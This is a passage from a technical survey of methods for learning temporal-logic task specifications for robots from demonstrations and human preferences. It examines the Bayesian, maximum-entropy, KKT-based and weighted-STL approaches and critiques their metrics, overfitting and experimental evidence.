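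One demonstration with a fork can correct the mistake if it comes early enough. Shah and colleagues intended one violation to cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations. Under that rule, a single "plate, bowl, fork" after five repetitions makes B much more probable than C. After 14 repetitions, it makes them equally probable, and after 15 or more, C remains more probable.

### Searching a large space

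With eight objects, there are too many candidate formulas to score one by one, so Shah and colleagues estimate the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. The program starts from some formula and repeatedly proposes another, always accepting a more probable formula and only sometimes accepting a less probable one. It estimates each formula's posterior probability as the share of time it spends at that formula. Each run used 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100. A formula the program never visits gets an estimated probability of zero, whatever its true posterior.

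They first tested the method on a simulated agent that visits waypoints in a two-dimensional plane and avoids threats. They knew the target formula and could generate as many correct demonstrations as they liked.

| Scenario | Required order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four waypoints in a fixed sequence | Prior 2 recovered the exact formula with enough examples. Prior 3 came closer with few examples but still missed it with 30. |
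| 2 | Three of five waypoints in sequence, the other two free | With 10 or more examples, both priors had the target among their five most probable formulas. |
| 3 | Five waypoints in any order | With 10 or more examples, the target was the most probable formula under both priors. |

In Scenario 1, they also compared the two likelihoods under prior 1. The likelihood that ignores complexity tended to favour simple, uninformative formulas. The posterior concentrated on fewer formulas as examples accumulated only with the clause-counting likelihood. This is good evidence that a learner without negative examples needs something like the size principle. They could not use prior 1 in Scenario 2 because it gives the target zero probability.

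The success in Scenario 3 depends on varied demonstrations. If the agent visits five waypoints in random order, the chance that a given pair appears in the same order in all ten demonstrations is 1 in 512. There are ten pairs, so the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most 2%. If a person always visits the waypoints in the same order out of habit, it happens to all ten pairs.

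Prior 3's failure in Scenario 1 is harder to explain. Shah and colleagues conclude from the three scenarios that enough evidence can overcome the bias of a prior. The mathematics supports this conclusion, because after 30 examples a formula that lacks one ordering clause is at a disadvantage of about a billion to one. The sampler is a more likely cause of the failure. With the paper's settings, prior 3 assigns the correct sequence a probability of 1 in 169,344, compared with about 1 in 70 for prior 2. If the program draws its proposals from the prior, as it does in the paper's worked example, 10,000 samples would probably not include the correct sequence.

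Even this explanation is uncertain, because the published settings don't match the reported behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that prior 3 is biased toward longer chains than prior 2. But for four waypoints, their settings give an average of 3.4 ordering clauses under prior 2 and only 0.9 under prior 3. The program may have used settings other than the published ones.

NeurIPS, where the original paper appeared in 2018, also published the referees' reports. One referee objected that the experiments reported only one run, although different users would give different demonstrations. Another called the experiments far too simple, while a third considered them suitable and the contribution significant.

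### The rule that four demonstrations broke

Inference with prior 3 on all 71 dinner-table demonstrations produced the overfit rule described earlier, that the fork goes down before the spoon, although four of the demonstrations broke it. With prior 2, the target formula was among the five most probable for every training-set size that Shah and colleagues tried.

The learner's tolerance for violations could explain how the extra rule survived. The target has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the objects and three for the order of the two plates and the bowl. The extra rule brings the total to 13. Adding it doubles the likelihood for each of the 67 demonstrations that obey it and lowers the likelihood for each of the four that don't.

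Shah and colleagues set ε to 4 × log 2 × the largest possible number of clauses, which is 37 for the table. This comes to about 103. The paper leaves room for three readings of how this number enters the calculation:

| Reading | Obeying demonstrations needed to outweigh one violation | Does the rule survive 67 to 4? |
|---|---|---|
| As they describe it in words, one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations | More than 64 | No |
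| ε is a penalty on the logarithm of the likelihood | More than 160 | No |
| ε goes into their likelihood ratio as a plain number | About 5.3 | Yes |

Reading ε as the plain number 103 fits the result but is very unlikely to be what was intended. A violated formula would get a likelihood of 103, while a six-clause formula that fits the demonstration would get only 2⁶ = 64, so the learner would rank some formulas higher because the demonstration violates them. A value of 103 is also impossible in the alternative likelihood, where ε must be a probability.

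Prior 3 doesn't explain the result, because with the published settings it makes the order with the extra rule ten times less probable than the target's order. The program may have used the plain number by mistake, or the sampler may have missed the target, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell.

Repetition may have added to the problem, because only six people produced the 71 demonstrations. A learner that treats the demonstrations as independent choices will overestimate how much they show about the order of forks and spoons.

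### Why 90% overlap can be a bad result

Shah and colleagues report more than 90% similarity between the inferred formulas and the targets. They measure similarity by the clause overlap described earlier, which is the fraction of two formulas' combined clauses that appear in both. To score a whole posterior, they average the similarity over its formulas, weighted by probability. They also report the best score among the five most probable formulas, which overstates the learner's performance because a user without the target can't tell which of the five is best.

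Suppose the target formula has ten clauses, and one of them keeps the robot's arm away from people. A formula that lacks only this clause scores 0.9. A formula that has all ten plus an unnecessary rule about spoons scores 10/11, or about 0.91. The scores are nearly equal, even though a robot following the first formula may injure someone, while the second formula only restricts the robot slightly more than necessary.

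In the dinner-table example, a formula can score high and still accept many wrong orders. A formula with none of the three ordering rules scores 9/12, or 0.75, although five-sixths of the possible orders of the eight objects violate the target. If the formula omits only the rule that the small plate precedes the bowl, it scores 0.92, but half of the orders it accepts are wrong. The score also penalises differences in wording that don't affect behaviour, because it compares clauses rather than the executions they accept. For example, B and "B AND F plate" accept the same executions but score 0.67.

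It would be more informative to report how often the learned formula accepts an execution that the target rejects, and how often it rejects one that the target accepts. When the target is known, as it was in these experiments, a researcher can estimate both rates by sampling executions.

### Judging air-combat exercises

In a third experiment, Shah and colleagues had no target formula against which to check the learned one. They simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged whether each had achieved three objectives: air superiority, destruction of a ground target, and friendly losses of no more than 25%. They compared the Bayesian learner with neural networks using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a single number no greater than 1.

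When both successes and failures were available for training, the Bayesian learner with prior 2 scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.83, so the Bayesian learner did better only on the third.

When trained only on successful missions, the transformer accepted every mission in the test set, while the Bayesian learner rejected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failed ones. This is an advantage of the size principle, because a learner that favors restrictive specifications can learn to reject failures without seeing any. On air superiority, however, the Bayesian learner's F1 score was 0.44, below the transformer's 0.50, so it must also have rejected many successful missions.

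The formulas that Shah and colleagues inferred from all 24 exercises show how this can happen. The third objective was only to limit friendly losses, but its formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the enemy to lose 75% of its aircraft. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't need these clauses, and explain that the events often occurred together with success. The formula scored 0.959 on the exercises it came from, yet it would reject a mission in which every friendly aircraft turned back early and landed safely. It is overfit for the same reason as C. An expert can spot the extra clauses by reading the formula and delete them, which is much harder with a neural network.

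### Acting on a belief

A posterior is only useful to a robot that has some way of acting on it. In their work on planning with uncertain specifications, Shah and colleagues define four criteria:

- **Most likely**: satisfy the single most probable formula and ignore the rest.
- **Maximum coverage**: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret**: add the probabilities of the satisfied formulas, subtract those of the violated ones, and make the result as large as possible.
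- **Chance constrained**: keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk, then apply the same weighted sum to those.

The interactive-training paper by Shah and colleagues gives a small example with two formulas, C and D. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to C, which requires the plate before the bowl, and 0.7 to D, which doesn't require the plate. If the robot places the bowl alone, it satisfies D and violates C, for a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it places the plate first, it satisfies both and scores 1. A robot that minimizes regret therefore places the plate, even though the more probable formula doesn't require it.

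This is sensible if the plate carries no penalty. The robot avoids a mistake if C is the target and does some unnecessary work if D is. But it also follows every rule that might apply, including the spurious ones the learner inferred. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such plans can be over-constrained, which is one reason they let the robot ask the teacher for assessments.

Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria on the table with eight objects. They used a posterior learned from 30 demonstrations, with 25 formulas in it and an average clause overlap with the target of 85%. The target was only the fourth most probable formula. They trained a simulated robot under each criterion and ran it 20,000 times:

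| Criterion | Formulas kept | Runs that violated the target | Different placement orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula was underconstrained because it lacked one of the target's ordering rules. Half the runs broke that rule, about as many as if the robot had placed two objects in random order. On a physical robot arm, using only the most probable formula led to 8 violations in 20 runs, and the other criteria led to none. These results are the best evidence in these papers for keeping a posterior instead of choosing one formula from it.

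With δ = 0.3, the robot kept only the three most probable formulas, which did not include the target, but it still made just 13 mistakes. A belief can prevent mistakes without containing the right formula if its formulas contain the right clauses between them and the robot can satisfy them together.

This protection makes the robot less flexible. The target allows 6,720 placement orders, but the minimum-regret robot used only 1,962 of them in 20,000 runs. Planning also takes more computation, because the state machine that tracks the formulas needs 3,025 states for all 25, compared with 193 for the most probable one.

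### When a belief protects and when it cannot

A belief can also help when the learner is confidently wrong. Suppose the robot has the posterior from two repetitions of "plate, bowl", with C at 64%, and someone has already laid a fork. If the robot had kept only C, every execution would now count as a violation, and it would have no reason to prefer any of them. With the full posterior, C and D can no longer be satisfied, but placing the plate and then the bowl still satisfies A and B and scores 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Placing the bowl alone satisfies only A and scores −0.92. The robot therefore continues with the plan the person would want, although it considers the target only 16% probable.

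Shah and colleagues turn the score into a training reward that the robot receives only once every formula is decided, with zero reward until then. A robot that leaves the bowl off the table indefinitely would receive zero, which is better than −0.60, so in a case like this one it could learn to stall.

Minimum regret also doesn't account for how serious a violation would be. Shah and colleagues describe a belief in which two formulas with a total probability of 20% forbid the robot from visiting a certain place, and a third with a probability of 80% requires the visit. Under minimum regret, the robot always goes there, which is reasonable if both mistakes are equally bad. If the ban exists because people work there, a 20% chance of endangering them may be far too high, but minimum regret penalizes a violation only by the formula's probability. Under maximum coverage, the robot stays away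 because that satisfies two formulas instead of one.

No criterion helps if every candidate lacks a clause the task requires. If the belief contains only A and D, the robot can place the bowl without a plate and receive the full reward of 1. The posterior would not reveal the problem, because its probabilities add up to 100% over whatever candidates the learner has. The clause may be missing because the template can't express it, the designer left out a proposition, the prior gives it zero probability, or the sampler never reached it. More demonstrations might help only in the last case.

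Conversely, if every candidate contains the same unnecessary clause, the robot will follow that clause whichever criterion it uses. C and D both forbid forks, so a robot that considers only these two will never choose to lay a fork, however it divides the probability between them.

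## What does a model of the demonstrator add?

The clause-counting likelihood does not account for how much effort a demonstration takes. If only the bowl mattered, a person who put down a plate first would be doing unnecessary work. A learner with a model of the demonstrator can treat this extra effort as evidence that the plate matters too. If a formula can be satisfied with less effort than the person used, it is probably missing a rule.

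Suppose the person always does the least work the target allows, and every placement takes the same effort. The demonstration is again "plate, bowl", and the candidates are the four earlier formulas plus a new one, E, which requires both objects in either order.

| Formula | Fewest placements that satisfy it | Does it explain "plate, bowl"? |
|---|---|---|
| A = F bowl | 1 | No |
| B = F bowl AND (NOT bowl U plate), the target | 2 | Yes |
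| C = B AND G NOT fork | 2 | Yes |
| D = F bowl AND G NOT fork | 1 | No |
| E = F plate AND F bowl | 2 | Yes |

One demonstration now eliminates A and D, even though it satisfies both. But B, C and E remain, because leaving out the fork saves effort whether or not forks are banned, and either order takes two placements. Repeating the demonstration changes nothing, so unlike the Bayesian learner, this one doesn't grow confident in C. That protection against overconfidence depends on the assumption that people minimise effort, which some demonstrator models don't make.

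### Comparing demonstrations with random actions

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) scores a formula by how much more often the demonstrator satisfies it (at rate s) than random actions would (at rate r). Many probability distributions over traces satisfy the formula at rate s, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes the least beyond that rate.

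In that distribution, the traces that satisfy the formula keep the relative probabilities they have under random actions, and so do the traces that violate it. Only the totals change, from r to s for the first group and from 1 − r to 1 − s for the second. A satisfying trace is therefore s/r times as probable as under random actions, and a violating trace (1 − s)/(1 − r) times. If k of n demonstrations satisfy the formula, its relative likelihood is

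(s/r)^k × ((1 − s)/(1 − r))^(n − k),

where the learner estimates s as k/n. For five demonstrations, this gives:

| Success rate of random actions | Demonstrations that satisfy the formula | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 of 5 | 2⁵ = 32 |
| 10% | 5 of 5 | 10⁵ = 100,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 5 | 8⁴ × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 910 |

The last row shows that a formula that is hard to satisfy can remain a candidate even after a failed demonstration. The first row covers rules that nobody could break, such as "never touch lava" in a room without lava. Obeying such a rule is no evidence for it, although clause counting would double its likelihood with every demonstration. A formula and its negation receive the same score, so to tell them apart, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions.

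This model doesn't include a preference for less work, so inference with it can still turn a habit into a requirement. Suppose a robot acts at random, at each step either placing one of the remaining objects or stopping, with every option equally likely. It satisfies A half the time, B and D each one time in six, and C one time in 24. With equal priors on these four formulas, two demonstrations of "plate, bowl" raise the probability of C to 88%, compared with 64% under clause counting. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove in general that when two formulas accept the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one never scores lower. They use this to skip most candidates during the search.

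In the experiment, a robot on a grid already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava". Five demonstrations were meant to teach it a second rule, that after stepping in water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. The program searched 930 candidates, computed the random success rate for only 172, and returned exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. The experiment tested one task on one small grid, and the candidates included the right rule.

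In the same paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue for learning formulas instead of rewards. They used a standard method to learn a numerical reward for recharging while avoiding lava. A robot that maximised this reward behaved well on the original grid, but when they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest reward went through lava. Joining two formulas with AND avoids this problem as long as one of them includes the rule against lava, because satisfying one formula can't compensate for violating the other.

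### Learning from a failed attempt

When the robot can slip, the maximum-entropy model wrongly assumes a demonstrator who can choose actions as if they knew in advance which slips would happen, so it gives too little weight to precautions and corrections. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces this model with one in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far.

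The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. A finished trace has value θ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. When the next step is random, the value is the average over the outcomes. When the demonstrator chooses the next step, each action has a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If one action guarantees success and the other guarantees failure, θ = 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing correctly and θ = 2 gives 88%. The learner adjusts θ until the model's success rate matches the demonstrator's. A compressed representation of the possible futures keeps the computation from growing exponentially with the length of the task.

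Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested both versions on a single failed attempt to reach a charger while avoiding lava. The new version made the true task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava" alone, "reach a charger" alone or no rule at all. The old version ranked the true task last of the four. A learner that requires consistency would reject the true formula, since the demonstration violates it.

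Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also scored eight formulas on six demonstrations of the water task, one of which failed. The full three-clause task came out about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up, which lacked the lava rule. The eight formulas were the possible subsets of the three correct clauses, so the test could show whether the method ranks a complete formula above an underconstrained one. It couldn't reveal overfitting, because no candidate had a superfluous clause. They call good priors "essential to avoid over fitting".

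### Searching from a surprising step

Scoring formulas is of little use without a way to find good ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, use the demonstrator model to direct the search, and look for small automata instead of formulas in a fixed template. Their program, DISS, repeats three steps:

1. It picks a small automaton that agrees with its current list of labelled traces, which starts out empty.
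2. It finds a step in the demonstration that would be surprising if this automaton described the task.
3. It changes the label of an alternative trace so that the demonstrator's choice becomes less surprising, and adds that trace to the list.

In their example, a robot slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the robot would probably have gone straight to the charger. DISS therefore labels the direct path unacceptable, and one of the simplest automata that agree with this label requires drying before recharging. Nobody has judged that path, just as nobody judged the list in Roy and colleagues' counterexample-guided search, so the label is a guess whose accuracy depends on the model of the demonstrator.

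DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations when given the recharge and lava rules and one unfinished demonstration. In a second test, it had two complete demonstrations but not those rules. It learned the drying rule in both tests and found probable automata in far fewer iterations than a search that tried automata in order of size. The learned automata still differed from the true one, partly because the differences had almost no effect on behaviour in that grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this "a fundamental limitation of demonstrations", because a learner needs strong priors or other information to distinguish two tasks that lead to nearly the same behaviour in a workspace.

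### Where a path bends

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while keeping an objective such as path length low. This lets the learner infer where the propositions hold as well as how the formula combines them, so the designer doesn't have to supply the whole labelling function. The designer still supplies the number of regions, their general shape (such as a box), and the form of the objective.

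A demonstrator's path can reveal the edge of a region. Suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (4, 0) with one stop in between, and the cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two steps. The cost is lowest, at 8, with a stop at (2, 0), but the demonstrator stops at (2, 1), for a cost of 10. Moving the stop down would reduce the cost at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, so if the demonstrator is efficient, something must prevent that move. If the task is to visit a box-shaped region, the lower edge of the box must be at height 1.

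The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions generalise this reasoning. Each constraint gets a multiplier, which can be nonzero only where the path touches the constraint's boundary. The multipliers must exactly balance the pull towards a lower-cost path. Chou, Ozay and Berenson explain in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that this means no small change can lower the cost without violating a constraint. The learner solves for regions that make the conditions hold for every demonstration, and if no regions do so exactly, it minimises the mismatch.

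The example gives no information about the upper edge of the box. Chou and colleagues' program can check whether a given point lies inside the region in every solution, outside it in every solution, or neither. If the assumptions hold, an answer of "inside" or "outside" is correct, and the other points remain undecided.

In a toy problem, a robot left the straight line to visit a box. The KKT method and TeLEx, which looks for tight thresholds, were both given the structure of the formula. The KKT method recovered the box exactly, while repeated runs of TeLEx returned different boxes, all tight. Tightness doesn't identify which edge caused the detour. This test favoured the KKT method, though, because the simulated demonstrator minimised exactly the cost that the method assumed.

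### Looking for a cheaper trajectory

KKT conditions alone can't recover the structure of the formula. They allow the demonstrator to choose a wasteful plan, such as visiting a region for no reason, provided the path is efficient given that plan. Under this assumption, even "true" can explain any demonstration. Chou and colleagues therefore add that the whole demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times the minimum, and search as follows:

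1. A solver proposes a formula and regions that fit the demonstrations, starting with the smallest formulas.
2. A planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies the proposal and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.
3. If the planner finds one, the proposal is wrong, because the demonstrator would have done something cheaper. The trajectory becomes a negative example and the search continues. Otherwise, the program returns the proposal.

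The guarantees become weaker as the learner has more to infer:

| Unknown | Assumption about the demonstrator | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Regions only | The path is locally optimal for the chosen plan | Every point the program declares inside or outside a region is classified correctly |
| Regions and structure | Also, the total cost is within 1 + δ of the minimum | The program returns a shortest formula that explains the demonstrations, if one exists |
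| Regions, structure and cost weights | The same, for some weights the designer allows | Any answer explains the demonstrations, but the search may never end |

All three guarantees require the target formula to be among the candidates. The second and third also require a planner that always finds a trajectory with a lower objective value if one exists, and the faster planner that Chou and colleagues used for complex robots can miss some. More importantly, a formula that explains the demonstrations may not be the target. In the table-setting example, the program could not return B because E also explains "plate, bowl" and is shorter.

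Chou and colleagues prove that stronger optimality assumptions can only shrink the set of formulas that explain the data. Even assuming perfect optimality doesn't determine whether the formula includes an extra rule if an optimal path would obey that rule anyway. In one experiment, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. On the first floor plan, going to the coffee machine before the goal required no detour, and the program left that rule out. On a second floor plan, the robot had to double back for the coffee, and with both demonstrations the program recovered the full formula.

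They also taught a simulated robot arm to press a tap button, grasp a cup and deliver it without tilting it. From two human demonstrations in virtual reality, the program recovered the true formula on its third proposal, taking about 30 minutes per proposal. Both demonstrations passed through a region where the arm could have handed over the cup, and the formula correctly included no rule about it. The same protection keeps a learner from banning forks. But if passing through the region had been compulsory, the demonstrations could have looked the same and the program would have missed the rule.

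### Other ways to use a contrast

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz also compare demonstrations with random behaviour, but they measure how badly each violates a formula. A trajectory's violation cost is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted for it to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting less. Their program looks for short formulas that demonstrations violate much less than random actions do.

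One test shows why the demonstrator's actions matter as well as the results. The target was to always be in a good state, but the action "try" reached that state only 1% of the time. The demonstrator always tried and succeeded once in three runs. 18 of 20 searches favoured the formula "always false" when the program used only the states, but all 20 found the target when it also used the actions.

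In a second test, a robot was supposed to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, but the program never recovered that rule. All 20 searches returned "the room is always clean", which is too strict, and "the room is clean again and again", which is too loose because it doesn't require vacuuming. Kasenberg and Scheutz call such formulas arguably better descriptions because they are simpler and produce the same behaviour in that environment. The behaviour could differ in a room that someone else might clean.

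*Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the robot's own attempts as negative examples instead of random behaviour. One neural network learns an STL formula that separates the demonstrations from the attempts, and another learns to control the robot so that it satisfies the formula. The robot's new attempts then become negative examples, which grow more relevant as the cycle repeats. But once the robot performs well, acceptable attempts are also labelled negative, and a formula that excludes them is overfit.

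Liu and colleagues tried the method on 300 demonstrations in which a robot visited region A or B, then C, and always avoided an obstacle. The final formula required the visits but left out the obstacle. They explain that the formula could classify the data without mentioning the obstacle, and that their training encourages simple formulas. The trained robot completed the task, but another controller could satisfy the same formula by driving through the obstacle.

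### When the demonstrator model is wrong

A person may take a detour for reasons unrelated to the task's rules. Suppose someone carrying soup to a table can walk 10 metres through a narrow passage or 15 metres around it. The rules allow the passage, but the person takes the longer route because they are afraid of spilling the soup.

With distance as the cost and δ = 0.2, Chou and colleagues' learner would reject the correct formula, "eventually reach the table", because the 10-metre route is below the limit of 15/1.2 = 12.5 metres. It would keep an overfit formula that also bans the passage. The KKT conditions can't reveal the mistake, because the person may have followed the longer route as efficiently as possible.

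With δ = 0.7, the limit is 8.8 metres and the learner accepts the correct formula. Now suppose the person must avoid the passage because someone else is asleep there. The person walks the same 15 metres and the learner again accepts "eventually reach the table", but this time the formula is underconstrained. No value of δ gives the correct formula in both cases, because the demonstrations are identical.

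Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations. This could work if the person's mistakes vary, but someone who takes the longer route every day, out of habit or because they don't know about the passage, will look consistent.

A better cost function could help. If the person considers the passage as much trouble as six extra metres, the short route costs 16 and the longer one 15, so the cost alone explains the detour. Chou and colleagues can learn such weights along with the formula. They recovered both exactly from four demonstrations in a simulated quadrotor task, where the demonstrator did minimise a cost of the assumed form. In the soup example, the designer would have to think to include a term for narrow spaces. Even then, one walk would fit both "the passage is banned" and "the passage is unpleasant".

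Models that allow for mistakes require a similar choice. With only one or two demonstrations, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fixed θ at 10 in DISS instead of estimating it from the data. If a real demonstrator is more erratic than this value implies, an accidental visit to a drying tile can look deliberate. If θ is too low, the learner may treat a deliberate visit as an accident.

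## What can be learned from preferences instead of demonstrations?

A comparison ranks two traces without showing whether either is acceptable. If a person carries soup the long way round, the short route may be forbidden or merely unpleasant. Asking them to compare the two routes doesn't settle which, because they would choose the long one in both cases. One response is to have an expert write the formula and use comparisons only to rank the traces that satisfy it. A few methods are designed to learn the formula from comparisons as well.

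### Weights on a fixed formula

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) takes the first approach. It proposes weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL), which attaches positive weights to the parts of an STL formula and to the time steps within operators such as G and F. The weights change a trace's robustness, which measures how strongly the trace satisfies or violates the formula, but they never change its sign, so the same traces satisfy the formula with or without the weights.

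Mehdipour and colleagues assumed the weights were already known. Ruya Karagulle, Necmiye Ozay and colleagues later developed ways to learn them from comparisons. In their version, each weight multiplies the margin of its part. Two clauses joined by AND, with margins a and b, have the score min(w₁a, w₂b). Doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratio k = w₂/w₁ matters, and we can write the score as min(a, kb).

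Suppose a delivery robot must always keep at least 1 metre from people and stay within 10 metres of its router. Four traces satisfy both clauses:

| Trace | Margin for people, a | Margin for router, b | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | Score, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| S | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With equal weights, Q beats P. If the person prefers P to Q, k must be greater than 2, and if they also prefer P to R, k must be less than 8. Any value in between explains both answers, but S beats P at k = 3 and loses to it at k = 6. Asking the person to compare P and S would show whether k is above or below 3.5. More answers can narrow the range further, but never to a single number as long as the person always prefers one trace to the other.

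### Eight participants and two traffic rules

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) tested this on two driving scenarios. The car had to stop at a stop sign in one, and wait or slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing in the other. For each scenario, they simulated 100 trajectories that obeyed the rule and arranged them in 50 pairs. Eight participants aged 25 to 35 chose the trajectory they preferred in each pair.

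The program tried 1,000 random weight settings on 35 of a participant's answers, then used the best one to predict the other 15. Karagulle and colleagues repeated this with ten random splits and compared it with two general methods, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) and the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model gives each trajectory a score, and the higher-scoring trajectory is more likely to be chosen as the difference in scores grows.

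| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random weights | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The differences are small for a pilot study with eight people, so the safest reading is that WSTL predicted choices about as well as the other methods. Some of the errors probably come from inconsistent answers. Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and every method did worse on those who were less consistent.

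Karagulle and colleagues also paired trajectories that obeyed the stop-sign rule with ones that broke it. After training on one participant's choices among safe trajectories, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the safe trajectory higher in only 40% of these pairs, and the support vector machine in 31%. WSTL necessarily scored 100%, because it gives a positive score to trajectories that satisfy the rule and not to those that violate it. Any method would also score 100% if a program first discarded the rule-breaking trajectories. WSTL's advantage over such a filter is that it yields one formula that control software can optimise directly.

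Comparing even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants, so in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues let the program choose each question. It keeps a probability for each of a finite set of weight settings, much as a Bayesian learner does for formulas, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. In a driving simulator, the learned weights agreed with 94% of the training answers and 79% of the validation answers.

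### Finding the best weights

Random sampling can miss the best weights. An exact search is hard because the weights of nested operators multiply each other. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, remove the products in two steps:

1. **Pruning.** If a trace satisfies the formula, parts with zero or negative robustness can't determine its score under any weights, so the program deletes them. For a violating trace, it deletes the parts with zero or positive robustness.
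2. **Logarithms.** The program replaces each product w × a with log w + log a. Larger numbers have larger logarithms, so the minimum and maximum still fall on the same parts.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver can find the weights that agree with the most comparisons.

In one experiment by Karagulle and colleagues, a robot had to visit region A or B, then C, and avoid an obstacle. Liu and colleagues' learner dropped the obstacle clause from a similar task, but here experts wrote the clause, so learning could not remove it. Karagulle and colleagues generated five pairs of trajectories and learned weights from an original set of answers, the same set with one answer reversed, and the same set with all five reversed. The robot took a different path each time. They present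 this as responsiveness to small changes in preference, but it also means one mistaken answer in five can change the robot's route.

The second experiment learned to rank Formula 1 cars. The formula had five clauses, covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. Karagulle and colleagues trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and predicted the order of finish in 2025. They also tried the formula without the clause on lap times. With cars that failed to start or finish included, the share of correctly ordered pairs was:

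| Formula | Training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|
| All five clauses | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Without lap times | 90.2% | 64.7% |

A designer who judged the formulas by their fit to the training data would have picked the one that predicted much worse. The missing clause can't fully explain this. With randomly sampled weights, both formulas averaged about 79% on the 2025 race, and when the experiment left out cars that failed to start or finish, both scored 81.7% with the new method. In that second case, the new method's better optimisation improved the fit to the training races but not the prediction, since random sampling averaged 82.5%. With only one test race, all of these differences are uncertain.

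### Rankings that no weights can produce

Some preferences cannot be represented by a formula, whatever its weights. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) examines which rankings a formula can produce as its weights vary. Satisfying traces always rank above violating ones, and traces with a robustness of exactly zero always tie. The tie matters for a rule such as "come to a full stop". STL expresses zero speed as "at least 0 and at most 0", which leaves no margin, so no trace can score above zero. The driving study avoided this by treating "stopped" as a yes-or-no fact with an infinite margin.

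Larger margins also never lower a score, so if the person thinks the robot stays too far from people, no choice of weights can represent that preference. Someone would have to add a clause with an upper limit on the distance.

The formula also can't represent a person who prefers both extremes to a compromise. Trace S lies between P and Q on both margins. As k increases, the ranking changes from Q, S, P to S, Q, P, then to S, P, Q, and finally to P, S, Q, so S never comes last.

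Karagulle and colleagues give a similar example with four traces and two clauses. They list seven of the 24 rankings as achievable, but two of those seven require contradictory weights and their list omits one achievable ranking, so the correct number is six.

They also show that the wording of a formula affects which rankings it can produce. If φ is the original formula, "φ OR φ" has the same meaning, but each copy can have its own weights. In the robot example, if the first copy scores traces by min(a, 10b) and the second by min(10a, 1.2b), the larger score is 4 for P, 3.6 for Q and 3.5 for S, so S now comes last. In the four-trace example, "φ OR φ" can produce all 24 rankings, while "φ AND φ" adds none to those φ can already produce. A designer who writes the same rule in two ways may therefore learn different preferences from the same answers.

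For the robot-navigation formula, Karagulle and colleagues tested whether weights could put 12 given trajectories in every possible order. The test failed, but because the condition it checks is sufficient and not necessary, every order may still be possible. They did find that the formula can rank some set of at least 45 signals in every order. Those signals don't have to obey the robot's dynamics, so we can infer little from this about the paths a real robot could take.

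### What the safety guarantee covers

Weights can't change which traces satisfy the formula. If someone prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, the learner can't fit that answer and still scores the full stop higher. This keeps careless answers from overriding a good rule, but it also means that preferences can't correct a bad one. If the expert writes a formula that bans forks, the ban stays no matter how many guests prefer forks. The driving study could not have revealed such an error, because the participants compared only trajectories that satisfied the formula.

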